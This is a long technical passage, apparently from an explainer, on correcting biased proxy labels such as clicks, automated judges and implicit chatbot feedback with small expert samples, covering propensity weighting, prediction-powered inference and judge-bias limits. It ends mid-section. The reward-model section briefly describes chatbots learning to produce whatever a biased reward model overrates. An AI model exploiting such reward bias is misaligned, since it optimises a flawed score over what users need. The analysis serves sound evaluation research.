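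All of this assumes the engineer knows the size of b. If the engineer has 100 expert labels and believes b is 0.05, each average gets half the weight. If b is really 0.2, the combination's typical error is 0.10, twice that of the expert labels alone. With these weights, the combination is more accurate than the expert labels alone only if b is below about 0.087. *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators* (Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues, 2022) calls this limit the bias threshold.

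For a single quantity, no weighting of the expert and behavioural averages is more accurate than the unbiased expert average at every possible bias. The obvious way to estimate the bias is to subtract the expert average from the behavioural average, but if the two are independent, the difference contains the random error of both. An engineer with too few expert labels to measure a page's quality therefore also has too few to measure the bias this way, although methods such as prediction-powered inference can do better by using items with both kinds of label. Weighting by random error alone is the riskiest choice, because a huge click log has almost no random error and would get almost all the weight, whatever its bias.

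The result changes a little for a ranker because it estimates the quality of many pages. With three or more quantities, some methods lower the total error whatever the true values are. But they aren't guaranteed to improve the estimate of any particular quantity, so a search engine's results could improve on average while getting worse for some medical query.

### Weighting two sources when training a model

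Learning theory extends the same trade-off from a single number to a whole model. It treats the expert labels as a small sample from the *target*, the task that matters, and the clicks as a large sample from a *source* that resembles it. Engineers train the model on both with the weighted loss described earlier, in which the experts' share is a. When clicks are practically unlimited, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the theory limits how much worse the result can be than the best available model to about

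a × √(d/n) + (1 − a) × G

Here n is the number of expert labels and d is the model's capacity, which for a simple linear model is roughly its number of weights. G measures how much the two sources differ. The first term is the risk of learning from too few expert labels, and the second is the error added by learning from clicks that measure something slightly different.

The formula is a straight line in a, so its lowest point is at one end. If n is greater than d/G², it is best to ignore the clicks, even if there are infinitely many. For a linear ranker with 1,000 weights and a G of 0.1, the threshold is about 100,000 expert labels. Below that number, the formula is lowest with all the weight on unlimited clicks. If the supply of clicks is limited, the best share can lie in between, and if there are very few, they may not be worth using at all.

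The threshold d/G² has the same form as s²/b² above. In the averaging problem, however, the weight moved gradually from the proxies to the experts, and s²/b² was merely the point at which they were equal. The switch is abrupt here because the theory adds up two worst cases. Engineers shouldn't take it literally, but it does suggest why large models are trained on clicks even where experts have graded a great deal. With a G of 0.1, Baidu's 397,572 expert grades would suffice for a capacity of about 4,000, and neural rankers have millions of weights. (Counting weights tends to overstate the capacity of a neural network, so the real gap may be smaller.)

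G is also hard to measure. Part of it comes from differences between the items in the two sources, for example when users click popular pages while experts grade a more varied selection. Engineers can estimate this part without any labels. The rest is the lowest combined error that any single model can achieve on both sources. If users click lurid pages that experts mark down, no model can fit both sources, and this part is large. Estimating it requires expert labels, which are scarce.

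### Which features absorb the error

Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, work out what happens inside a linear regression, which predicts an outcome as a weighted sum of features. Let β be the weights it would learn from the true outcome. Now train it on a proxy, and describe the proxy's error (proxy minus truth) by another regression, with weights α on the features and γ on the true outcome. They prove three propositions:

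- The learned weights shift by γβ + α.
- The prediction errors are then correlated with the features, so the model is systematically too high for some kinds of item and too low for others.
- The mean squared error rises by at least the square of this shift, scaled by the size of the features.

If the error is uncorrelated with both the features and the outcome, α and γ are zero and the regression recovers the right weights.

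In this invented example, a feature is +1 for lurid headlines and −1 for plain ones, and half the pages have each kind. Pages with lurid headlines have an average relevance of 0.4 and those with plain headlines 0.6, so the correct weight on the feature is −0.10. As before, 30 per cent of labels flip. In the last two rows of the table, lurid headlines also add 0.1 to a page's click rate and plain ones subtract 0.1.

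| Training labels | Weight on lurid headline | Added squared error |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | −0.10 | 0 |
| Random flips | −0.04 | 0.0036 |
| Flips and headline effect | +0.06 | 0.0256 |
| Flips and headline effect, feature removed | none | 0.0100 |

Random flips produce an error that is correlated with the outcome, because a flip can only lower a yes or raise a no. In the propositions' notation, γ is −0.6. This error shrinks every feature's weight by the same factor, so predictions move towards the middle but keep their order. The headline effect adds 0.1 to α for one feature, which is enough to change the sign of that feature's weight.

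Removing a feature can improve predictions when a model is trained on a proxy for the truth. Mikhaeil and colleagues credit Zanger-Tishler and colleagues with the general result that a feature makes predictions worse if, with the other features held fixed, it is related to the proxy in one direction and to the truth in the other. One example is the level of policing in a neighbourhood, when a model uses arrests as a proxy for crime. Mikhaeil and colleagues get even better predictions by modelling how the proxy arises, but this requires solid outside knowledge of the process.

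Removing a feature also fails when other features reveal the same thing. A ranker that doesn't see headlines may still see exclamation marks or the name of the site. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, studied the same problem with social groups on seven datasets, including income and credit risk records and two sets of medical images. In some runs they removed some or all members of a disadvantaged group from the training data, and in others they changed the group's positive labels to negative. They also varied how well the remaining features revealed who belonged to the group, and kept the test data unbiased. Missing examples led to less discrimination than people usually assume, because a model can still apply what it learned from everyone else to the missing group. Biased labels could be far more harmful when other features revealed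 who belonged to the group, because the model then learned to treat that group differently.

### Deep networks and massive label noise

Some well-known experiments seem to suggest that deep networks can cope with almost any number of wrong labels. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added randomly labelled images to correctly labelled ones. Networks still classified over 90 per cent of the MNIST test digits correctly with 100 random labels for every correct one, and over 85 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test photographs with ten.

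Among 101 labels for images of a 7, one is correct by design and about ten more are correct by luck, so "7" appears about 11 times and every other digit about ten times. As with the two pages, the errors spread evenly and roughly cancel out, while the small surplus of correct labels always favours the right digit.

To reach 90 per cent accuracy on MNIST, the network needed about 2,000 correct labels when each came with ten random ones, and about 10,000 when each came with fifty. Counting the random labels, the total grew about 23-fold, from 22,000 to 510,000. This is roughly what the rule for flipped labels would predict, because the share of labels that were correct by design fell from 1/11 to 1/51, and the square of that ratio is 21.5.

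Rolnick and colleagues allowed the errors to depend on the correct class "but not on the image itself". They could label some 7s as 1s, but a badly written 7 was no more likely to get the wrong label than a clear one. When they skewed the errors towards particular digits, with 20 noisy labels per correct one, accuracy hardly changed until the most common wrong label was about as common as the right one. Their results don't cover errors that depend on the item, such as the headline effect.

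If there are c classes and every wrong class is equally likely, the correct label remains the most common one until the share of wrong labels reaches (c − 1)/c, or 90 per cent with ten classes. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that below this limit certain deep networks reach the best possible accuracy as the data grow, without any correction for the errors. But *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues, 2022) shows that the limit can be as low as 50 per cent, even with many classes, if the errors in each class all go to one other class. Clicks and pairwise preferences have only two possible values, so their limit is always 50 per cent, and the higher figures for images with ten or a thousand classes don't apply to them.

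These limits also assume a lot of data. A large network can memorise individual wrong labels when there isn't enough data to outweigh them, and then even random errors harm the model.

### Errors that depend on the item

Oyen and colleagues also tested errors that depend on the item's features, using artificial data for which they knew the correct labels. Accuracy suffered most when they gave the most plausible wrong label to the clearest examples, those furthest from the boundary between two classes. It fell significantly with only 10 or 20 per cent of labels wrong. Errors close to the boundary did less damage. In search, this would mean that users who consistently click a certain kind of plainly bad page are a bigger problem than raters who disagree about mediocre pages.

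On photographs the difference was smaller. With 20 per cent of CIFAR-10 labels wrong, one of the best methods for handling label noise reached 90.5 per cent accuracy when the errors depended only on the class and 89.9 per cent when they depended on the image. With 40 per cent wrong, it reached 86.3 and 78.3 per cent respectively. *Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning* (2020) likewise found that errors that depend on the features harm deep networks more than errors that depend only on the class.

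Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, explain why more data can't repair some of this damage. They define a *relative signal strength* for each item. For yes-or-no labels it is

(expected noisy label − 0.5) / (expected true label − 0.5)

or zero if the two lie on opposite sides of 0.5. Random flips give every item a signal strength of 1 − 2e. Now take a page that would satisfy only 45 per cent of searchers. Flips at 30 per cent change its expected label to 0.48, which is still on the correct side, but a headline worth 0.1 lifts it to 0.58, and its signal strength is zero.

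Suppose a share ε of items has little or no signal. For yes-or-no labels, Zhu and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method trained only on the noisy labels has an error rate at least ε/2 higher than that of the best possible classifier. Their bound also includes a term that shrinks as the data grow, but the ε/2 remains. If a tenth of the items have no signal, the loss is five percentage points of accuracy. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (2023) derives a similar lower bound, proportional to the level of noise. Both papers also find that training on the labels as if they were all correct is close to the best one can do, so a cleverer algorithm can't do much better without outside information, such as expert labels.

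Human labelling errors generally depend on the item being labelled. In *Human-annotated label noise and their impact on ConvNets* (2023), 32 people labelled aerial and satellite scenes, and their mistakes clustered on certain categories and images. Training on these mistakes harmed image networks significantly more than training on evenly spread errors did.

However, an error that depends on the item doesn't always put the wrong answer in the majority. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) collected labels for the CIFAR photographs from paid crowd workers. In the worst of its ten-class label sets, 40 per cent of the labels are wrong. Zhu and colleagues used these labels to train a simple classifier on the output of a network that had learned to describe images without labels. The classifier was right on 95.7 per cent of test images. They estimate that at most about 4 per cent of images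 have no signal. Even if people often mistake a blurry cat for something else, enough data will recover the right answer as long as "cat" remains the most common label for such pictures. The 4 per cent estimate is therefore a much better guide to the damage than the 40 per cent error rate.

Random label errors can change a ranking even when they don't change how any item is classified. Zhu and colleagues prove that label flips never change the best yes-or-no answer if they are equally likely in both directions and their rate stays below one half, even if that rate differs between items. But differing rates can change the order of two items. Suppose raters find page A hard to read and get 40 per cent of its labels wrong, but only 10 per cent of page B's. Page A's relevance of 0.7 becomes an expected label of 0.54, while page B's 0.6 becomes 0.58. Both are still above one half, but B now ranks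 first. Asking raters directly which page is better avoids this problem, because the order is then a yes-or-no question.

### Reward models

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports that people choosing between two chatbot answers disagree more when the prompt is complex or ambiguous, and calls learning accurate reward models from such data an open challenge. *CleanRM* (2026) shows mathematically that when an answer has a high chance of being labelled wrongly, ordinary training pushes the reward model to memorise the wrong label.

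*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) tested purely random errors by swapping the preferred and rejected answers in up to half of a public preference dataset. For a small model, the average gap in score between the two answers halved when 16 per cent of the pairs were swapped, and for a larger model it halved at 33 per cent. The flip formula predicts halving at 25 per cent, which is roughly consistent with these results.

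In the same experiment, the correlation between an answer's score and its length rose from 0.16 to 0.39 as the share of swapped labels rose to one half, which the formula doesn't predict. Labels swapped half the time contain no preference for long answers or for anything else, so the tendency to score long answers higher must have come from the models or the way they were trained. Random errors in the labels can therefore leave a systematic error in the reward model, because less real signal remains to outweigh any bias the model already has.

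Even a small systematic error in the labels carries over into the model's scores. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) gives an example in which raters' condition while working pushes their judgements in one direction, raising the chance of preferring one answer from 0.50 to 0.53. A reward model that fits this exactly gives the favoured answer a lead of ln(0.53/0.47), or 0.12, over an equally good one. This would hardly matter if the model only scored existing answers, but a chatbot trained on those scores can learn to produce whatever earns the extra 0.12. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) found that systematically rewarding wrong answers can stall or ruin such training, while moderate random errors mostly slow it down.

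## Correcting proxy labels with a small expert sample

Collecting more proxy labels does not remove a systematic error, so correcting it requires another source of information. This is usually a modest number of expert labels, although engineers can instead measure position bias with a small experiment on users. Methods that assume more about the error can generally repair more of a model, but they fail worse when the assumptions are wrong.

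### Dividing clicks by the chance that users looked

*Inverse propensity weighting* corrects clicks for position bias. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, start from a simple model in which users click a result if they look at it and find it relevant:

chance of a click = chance that users examine the position × relevance of the page

The chance of examination is the *propensity*. An engineer who knows it can divide by it to recover the relevance.

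Suppose again that page A would satisfy 70 per cent of searchers and page B 60 per cent, but the search engine shows B first and A fourth. Everyone looks at the first result, and a quarter of users look at the fourth. In 1,000 searches, B gets about 600 clicks and A about 175. Dividing each page's clicks by its propensity, the share of users who look at its position, gives 600/1 = 600 for B and 175/0.25 = 700 for A, which restores the right order.

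In training, the division becomes a weight on each click's loss, so a click in fourth place counts four times as much as one in first place. Joachims and colleagues use a loss that includes only clicked results, so nobody has to guess whether a missing click meant "irrelevant" or "not seen". Each click is also a separate training example, so the method works for queries that only one person ever types, where click counts per page would be useless.

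The weighted loss is unbiased if users have some chance of seeing every relevant page. If nobody scrolls to a page, it gets no clicks, and weighting can't correct for that. Clicks at rarely seen positions get large weights, which make the weighted counts vary more. In the example, A's click count typically varies by about 12 from one set of 1,000 searches to the next, so its weighted count varies by about 48. If A were in tenth place with a propensity of 0.1, the weighted count would vary by about 81. Engineers often cap the weights, which makes the result more stable but adds some bias.

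To find the propensities, Joachims and colleagues swap the top result with a lower one in a small share of searches. If a page gets clicks in 40 per cent of searches when it is first and in 10 per cent when it is fourth, the fourth position has a quarter of the first position's propensity. Only these ratios matter, since multiplying all the weights by the same number doesn't change which ranker has the lowest loss. They ran this experiment for seven days on a search engine for scientific articles and found that the chance of a user examining a result fell to about 12 per cent of its value at the top.

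Estimating the propensities from ordinary logs is riskier. Search engines put better pages higher, so the top position gets more clicks partly because its pages are better. *Unconfounded Propensity Estimation for Unbiased Ranking* (2023) adjusts for page features to separate the effect of position from that of page quality. The size of the correction can vary a lot. *Feature-Enhanced Network with Hybrid Debiasing Strategies for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2023) derives weights from click ratios at a real search engine, and they rise from 1 in first place to only 2.51 in tenth. Joachims and colleagues assumed in their simulations that examination falls as 1/rank, so a click in tenth place had a weight of 10.

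Those simulations generated clicks from a Yahoo dataset of expert grades, and about a third of the clicks landed on irrelevant pages. As the number of clicks grew, the weighted ranker approached the quality of one trained on all the expert grades. The unweighted ranker hardly improved with more clicks, although it was better than the weighted one when there were few. The researchers also tested the method with wrong propensities. Overestimating the small ones did little harm, because it leaves part of the position bias in place. Underestimating them could be harmful, because it gives a few clicks far too much weight.

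These clicks follow the model of behaviour that the method assumes. Joachims and colleagues prove that random mistakes don't change which ranker is best, as long as the chance that a user clicks a page after looking at it depends only on whether the page is relevant, and is higher if it is. A lurid headline breaks this condition because it also raises that chance. If it adds 0.15 to page B's click rate, B's weighted count is 750 and B is ahead again. Users who click the top result because they trust the search engine also break the condition. The method can account for such effects only if somebody models and measures them.

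### Correcting only a few features

Many proxy errors have causes other than position. In *Predicting with Proxies*, Bastani (2018) studied hotel recommendations on Expedia, where clicks are plentiful and purchases are scarce. Customers click on expensive hotels that they won't book, so a model trained on clicks recommends hotels that cost too much. Purchases correspond to expert labels here because they are scarce and measure the outcome that matters.

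When Bastani compared a linear model of clicks with a linear model of purchases, nearly all the weights were about the same except the one on price. Her estimator exploits this pattern in two steps. It first fits weights w₀ to the proxy data. It then fits the scarce data by choosing the weights w that minimise

average squared error on the scarce labels + λ × sum of |w − w₀| over all features

The penalty in the second step is an *L1 penalty*, which adds up the absolute changes to the weights. Yahoo's method for tuning a ranker, described earlier, adds up squared changes instead. Squaring a tiny change makes the penalty on it almost zero, so the fit makes tiny changes to every weight, and most of these changes are noise. An L1 penalty grows at the same rate from zero onwards, so most weights keep exactly the values learned from the proxy data, and only those with strong evidence against them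 change.

This example uses an invented model with 100 uncorrelated features and unlimited clicks. The click model's weight on price is wrong by 0.3 and its other weights are correct. The expert sample is small, so each weight estimated from it alone has a standard error of 0.05. The L1 penalty moves each estimated difference between the two models' weights 0.15 towards zero, and sets differences smaller than 0.15 to zero. The table shows the total expected squared error across all 100 weights. The last column is for a click model with the same total squared bias spread evenly, so that every weight is wrong by 0.03.

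| Method | Bias in price only | Bias in all 100 features |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks alone | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Expert labels alone | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Best weighted average of the two | 0.066 | 0.066 |
| Two-step estimator | 0.025 | 0.090 |

If the bias is only in the price weight, the expert data need to correct only one weight, and the two-step estimator does much better than averaging. When the bias is spread across many weights, each error is too small to distinguish from noise, so the estimator corrects almost none of them and does no better than using the clicks alone. A smaller penalty would let it correct more of the bias, but it would also fit more noise.

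Bastani proves that averaging two models, or training on both sources with more weight on the scarce labels, reduces the error by at most a constant factor compared with using the better source alone. The two-step estimator can reach the same accuracy with exponentially fewer scarce labels, in terms of the number of features. She also notes that without some such structure, estimating the bias can be harder than fitting the right model directly from the scarce labels.

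The bias also has to lie in features that the model has, or it spreads over related ones. Neural networks are harder to correct because no single weight represents price, so a bias that is simple to describe may involve thousands of weights. Engineers could instead add a small correction to the network's score, based on a few named features, but they would have to guess which features to include.

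### Prediction-powered inference

An engineer who only wants to know an average, such as the share of a chatbot's answers that experts would accept, can make far weaker assumptions. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gives a method that assumes nothing about the model supplying the proxy labels. The engineer has experts label a small random sample, measures the proxy's average error on that sample, and subtracts this error from the proxy's average over the remaining items.

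Suppose an automated judge accepts 80 per cent of 100,000 answers. Experts grade another 1,000 and accept 72 per cent of them, while the judge accepts 79 per cent of the same 1,000. The judge is seven points too generous, so the corrected estimate is 73 per cent. The usual form of the method has a tuning weight λ:

estimate = λ × (average proxy label on the large set) + average on the expert sample of (expert label − λ × proxy label)

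With λ = 1 this is the calculation above. With λ = 0 it ignores the judge and gives the experts' 72 per cent, and with λ = 0.7 it gives 72.7. Any fixed λ leaves the estimate unbiased, because whatever the first term adds on average, the second takes away. The best value is

λ = covariance of the two labels / ((1 + n/N) × variance of the proxy label)

where n is the number of expert labels and N the number of items with only a proxy label. If N is practically unlimited and the correlation between the two labels is r, the variance of the estimate is

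(s²/n) × (1 − r²)

Here s is the standard deviation of an expert label. The experts alone would have a variance of s²/n, so n expert labels now act like n/(1 − r²). For 1,000 expert labels and a proxy with the same variance, this gives:

| Correlation r | Worth with λ = 1 | Worth with the best λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 714 | 1,099 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 1,333 |
| 0.7 | 1,667 | 1,961 |
| 0.9 | 5,000 | 5,263 |

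The first row shows that subtracting a poorly correlated proxy adds more noise than it removes. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this weakness of the original method by choosing the weight λ from the data.

The proxy's bias doesn't appear in these formulas because the correction removes any constant error. A judge who scores every answer 0.3 too high is as useful as an otherwise identical judge with no bias. In the earlier case, where an engineer averaged expert and proxy labels without comparing them item by item, unlimited proxy labels were worth a fixed number of expert labels that depended on the bias. Here they multiply the effective number of expert labels. The gain comes from having both labels on the same items, which makes part of their random variation cancel out.

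*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) tested the method on six sets of machine translations that people had already scored. The researchers repeatedly hid all but 20 to 200 of the human scores and checked whether a 95 per cent confidence interval contained the true difference between two translation systems. Intervals based only on GEMBA, an automated judge, were very narrow and contained the true difference about 30 per cent of the time. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95 per cent of the time and were narrower than those based on the human scores alone.

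Gao and colleagues also show that the relevant correlation depends on the question. For a comparison of two systems, the difference between the judge's scores must correlate with the difference between the human scores. A judge may agree well with humans overall just by recognising which sentences are hard to translate, but this doesn't help identify the system that translates them better. The share of human labels saved is about r², where r is the relevant correlation, so a correlation of 0.7 saves about 49 per cent. Because r is squared, a negative correlation can also save labels.

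With very few expert labels, the engineer can't estimate λ or the variance well. Gao and colleagues found in simulations that the usual test could then too often report a difference that didn't exist. They offer another test for small samples, but it requires symmetric errors.

### Training a judge and correcting it

An engineer can also use the expert labels to improve the proxy itself, for example by fine-tuning a language model to imitate them. But a model usually makes smaller errors on the examples it trained on. If the engineer measures the model's bias on those examples, the correction will be too small and the result will look too certain. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) reports that reusing the training data in a housing price example made confidence intervals too narrow, so they contained the right value less often than they should.

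A simple solution is to split the expert labels, using one part for training and the other for correction. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) uses the labels more efficiently. For example, an engineer might divide them into ten parts, train ten models that each leave out a different part, and measure each model's errors on the part it hasn't seen. Every label is then used for both training and correction, and no model is checked on its own training data.

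In *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify*, Ye, Zhao and Wang (2025) worked out how to divide expert labels between fine-tuning a model and correcting its estimates, and which training objective to use. Most training minimises the average squared error, which includes any constant bias. The correction removes constant bias, so Ye and colleagues train the model to minimise only the variance of its errors. On a dataset of wine reviews, this reduced the variance of the final estimate by 22 to 42 per cent compared with the usual objective. Their full method needed 48 to 54 per cent fewer expert labels to match the accuracy of a plain average of expert ratings. With very small samples, adjusting the prompt worked better than fine-tuning.

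Another approach estimates how often the judge makes each kind of mistake. In the earlier search example, users clicked 40 per cent of relevant pages and 10 per cent of irrelevant ones, so a true share of 0.7 appeared as a click rate of 0.31. An engineer who knows both rates can work backwards:

true share = (observed share − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

This gives (0.31 − 0.10)/0.30 = 0.7. But the rates come from a small expert sample, and dividing by 0.30 more than triples any error in the numerator. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the share and both rates together and keeps the rates within a plausible range calculated from the expert sample. This can introduce some bias but reduces variance. The paper reports a mean squared error up to about 9 per cent lower than the alternatives.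 A version that estimates separate rates for answers on which the judge was more or less confident did up to about 30 per cent better than the strongest alternative, with the largest gains when expert labels were scarce.

### Copying, liking and silence

Behavioural labels from chatbots have a problem similar to position bias, because many satisfied users never copy or share an answer. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, propose a method called ImplicitRM that trains a reward model on such feedback. It treats the observed label as a product:

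copied = user likes the answer × user is inclined to give feedback

Both factors are 0 or 1, so there are four groups of answers:

| Group | User likes it | Inclined to give feedback | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | yes | yes | copied |
| Negative and active | no | yes | not copied |
| Positive and passive | yes | no | not copied |
| Negative and passive | no | no | not copied |

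A copied answer must belong to the first group. For an uncopied answer, ImplicitRM estimates the chance that it belongs to each of the other three. For example, the model might currently estimate that 80 per cent of users like the answer to a factual question and that 90 per cent are inclined to copy a good one. The chance of no copy is then 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28, and the chance that the user liked the answer but was passive is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. If the answer isn't copied, the chance that the user liked it is therefore 0.08/0.28, or 29 per cent. In casual conversation, where perhaps only 10 per cent are inclined to copy anything, the same calculation gives 78 per cent. Training then treats the uncopied answer as 29 per cent good in the first case and 78 per cent good in the second, instead of counting both as bad.

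Wang and colleagues prove that this training loss is unbiased if the estimated chances of belonging to each group equal the true ones. This condition is hard to meet because the feedback log shows only the product of the chances of liking and acting. A copy rate of 8 per cent could mean that 80 per cent of users like the answer and 10 per cent of those copy it, or the reverse. The losses for the two parts of the model have the same form with liking and acting swapped, so a good fit to the log doesn't show that the model has separated them correctly. A search engine can measure examination by moving a page to another position, but no equally simple experiment changes how inclined a user is to copy things without changing the answer. A small set of expert labels or direct ratings could help separate liking from acting.

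The tests of ImplicitRM don't resolve this, because they used simulated feedback instead of copying or sharing by real users. Wang and colleagues took three public datasets of explicit ratings, reduced the ratings to good or bad, and simulated feedback on each answer with a probability that depended on its true rating. They kept the ratings out of training and used them for testing. They report more accurate reward models and better chatbots after training. The results show that the method can work when users behave like the simulation.

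### The factor-of-two limit

Prediction-powered inference saves the most expert labels when the proxy labels correlate strongly with them, which is hard to achieve when evaluating the newest models. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased correction can save more than half the expert labels, even with unlimited automated labels.

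To see roughly why, suppose a model gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, and an equally accurate judge gets a different ten wrong. The judge marks the model wrong whenever their answers differ, which happens on 20 questions, but the model is wrong on only ten of these. The correlation between the judge's marks and the correct ones is 0.67, so 1,000 expert labels are as useful as 1,800 would be without the judge. If the model and judge instead make mistakes independently, they sometimes agree on a wrong answer, and the 1,800 falls to about 1,640. A judge that gets 99 per cent right and makes independent mistakes would raise it to nearly 10,000.

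A company most wants to save on experts when it evaluates its best model, but there may be no better judge for that model, so the limit applies. Dorner and colleagues tested the savings on MMLU, a set of exam questions, and MT-Bench, a set of conversations. The savings exceeded a factor of two only when a leading model judged a much weaker one. The experiments used models from 2024, but the proof depends only on the judge's accuracy relative to the model's, so it also applies to crowd workers who stand in for experts. The limit matters less when the judge has extra information, such as the correct answers or the results of running a program, which can make it more accurate than the model.

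According to the same paper, a judge that usually agrees with experts can still rank models in the wrong order. If a judge agrees with experts 90 per cent of the time and all its errors go in one direction, its average score for a model will be ten points too high or too low. If it overrates one model and underrates another, it can reverse the order of two models up to 20 points apart. Leading models often differ by only a few points, so the agreement rate would have to exceed 99 per cent to guarantee their correct order by itself.

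A judge can even reverse a ranking completely. This happens when every model gets all the yes-or-no questions right that the judge does, and some others as well. Each additional correct answer differs from the judge's and is counted as a mistake, so the best model gets the lowest score. Dorner and colleagues illustrated this by having GPT-4, which gets 84 per cent of the exam questions right, judge Claude Sonnet and hypothetical versions of it with wrong answers corrected.

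### When quality and bias look the same

Automated judges often prefer longer answers, and one tempting solution is to estimate this preference from the judge's own choices and subtract it. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, show that the choices don't contain the necessary information. They use a common model for comparisons, in which the log-odds that the judge prefers answer A to answer B are

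(quality of A − quality of B) + c × (length of A − length of B) + position effect

The coefficient c is the judge's preference for length. Suppose a judge prefers the longer of two answers 62 per cent of the time (log-odds of 0.5). The answers may be equally good, with length adding 0.5 to the log-odds, or the longer answer may be better by 0.5, with length having no effect. Both explanations predict the same choices, however many answers and comparisons there are. Xu and colleagues confirmed this on 48 sets of real judgements, where multiplying the number of comparisons by 26 added no information about c. The position effect can be measured, because an engineer can show the same two answers in both orders.

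Software that estimates c anyway has to rely on an assumption, typically that length and quality are unrelated. Xu and colleagues tested what happens when they are related. On SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human scores, longer summaries tended to be better. The method found a 0.52 share of the truly best summaries without correcting for length, and 0.43 with the correction. On Nectar, a set of chatbot answers ranked by GPT-4, the correction lowered the share from 0.58 to 0.52. The Nectar result is weaker evidence because its reference ranking also comes from a model, which may favour long answers.

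The correction helped where length was misleading. LLMBar includes pairs of answers where the worse one looks more attractive. In one group of these pairs, GPT-4o mini chose the longer answer 40 per cent of the time, while human annotators preferred it only 13 per cent of the time. Correcting for length and formatting raised agreement with the humans from 58 to 86 per cent. Xu and colleagues fitted the correction here to human labels, which contain information missing from the judge's choices.

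Researchers can also use a few trusted labels to decide whether to correct at all. Xu and colleagues apply the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with a small set of trusted comparisons at least as well as the uncorrected ranking does. With ten or more comparisons, this check never applied the correction wrongly in their tests, although with 60 independent sets of answers they can't rule out an error rate of up to 6 per cent. With 40 trusted comparisons, however, it applied the correction in only 59 per cent of the cases where length was misleading.

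An engineer without expert labels can instead write every answer in a short and a long version with the same content. The two versions are then equal in quality, so any preference for the longer one reveals c. This works for biases toward features that the engineer can vary without changing the content, such as padding or formatting. It would be much harder for a bias such as a judge's preference for confident but wrong medical advice, because changing the advice changes the quality.

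*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) also avoids expert labels. Its method measures how far a judge's scores move when someone reformats the answers, then compresses the scores and adds random noise to limit the effect of such changes. The adjusted scores of four judges kept a correlation of 61 to 99 per cent with the original rankings. The method guarantees this limit only for a fixed set of judgements and for biases no larger than the measured ones. It also does not correct the judge's other mistakes, because its standard is what the same judge would have decided without the bias.

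### Correcting an average and correcting every score

A corrected average doesn't make the individual labels correct. Suppose a judge scores long answers 0.1 too high and short ones 0.1 too low, and the two are equally common. The judge's average score is right, so prediction-powered inference has nothing to correct. But a reward model trained on these labels will still favour long answers.

Correcting an average takes relatively few expert labels. If the difference between the expert's and the judge's score has a standard deviation of 0.5, 400 expert labels measure the average difference with a standard error of 0.025. If the difference varies between 1,000 kinds of query, measuring it equally well for each kind takes 400,000 expert labels, about as many as the whole Baidu dataset has. Real items also don't divide neatly into kinds, and an engineer may not know which differences to look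 for.

Methods that correct a model's training need fewer expert labels when they assume that the error has a simple form, such as depending only on position or involving only a few features. Prediction-powered inference can also estimate the weights of a simple regression, because these depend on a limited number of averages. Neither approach provides a reliable correction for every page when training a large neural ranker.

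With 1,000 expert labels, an engineer can tell quite accurately whether a new ranker is better overall, but may learn little about how it handles unusual medical queries, which make up a tiny share of the traffic. If those queries matter, experts have to label enough of them separately.

### Why the expert sample has to be current

The correction for an average assumes that the judge's average error is the same on the expert sample as on the outputs being averaged. This is reasonable if the engineer picks the sample at random from those outputs. But companies often want to reuse expert labels from an earlier system.

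Suppose the judge overestimated the share of acceptable answers from last year's chatbot by two percentage points. The new chatbot writes longer, more confident answers, and the judge overestimates its share by eight points. The judge accepts 80 per cent of the new answers, so the old correction gives 78 per cent when the true figure is 72. More automated labels would narrow the interval around 78 without moving it towards 72. Dorner and colleagues stress that a judge's bias can depend strongly on the model it evaluates, and Shen and colleagues require both of their samples to come from the same model.

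Choosing which current outputs to label can cause the same problem. Song and colleagues found that when the chance of having a label depends on the missing value itself, every method they tried gave biased estimates, including the one that used only the expert labels. This could happen if experts mostly see answers that users complained about. Engineers can still sample some kinds of output more heavily, such as medical answers, if they record each item's chance of selection and divide by it, as with clicks. Every kind of output needs some chance of being selected.

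Training on proxy labels makes old expert samples particularly unreliable, because it shifts the outputs towards what the proxy overrates. If a judge overrates confident medical advice, a ranker trained on its labels will move pages with such advice towards the top. An expert sample drawn from the old top results may contain hardly any of these pages, so the engineer has to draw a new sample from the results that users now see.

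## Search data labelled by both experts and users

Corrections for biased clicks depend on assumptions about how users behave. Engineers can check those assumptions only on search results that have both clicks and expert grades, and companies have released little such data. The best-known results seem to contradict each other. At one commercial search engine in 2006, a ranker trained on raw clicks beat one trained on expert grades, even when both were scored against expert grades. On Baidu's data from 2022, many click-trained rankers ranked results less well than a word-matching formula from the 1990s.

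### Weak agreement, but a better ranker

Dou and colleagues, whose data came from the 2006 search engine, first measured how well its clicks agreed with its experts. They took pairs of documents for the same query and checked whether the document with more clicks also had the higher grade. Their measure was Kendall's tau-b:

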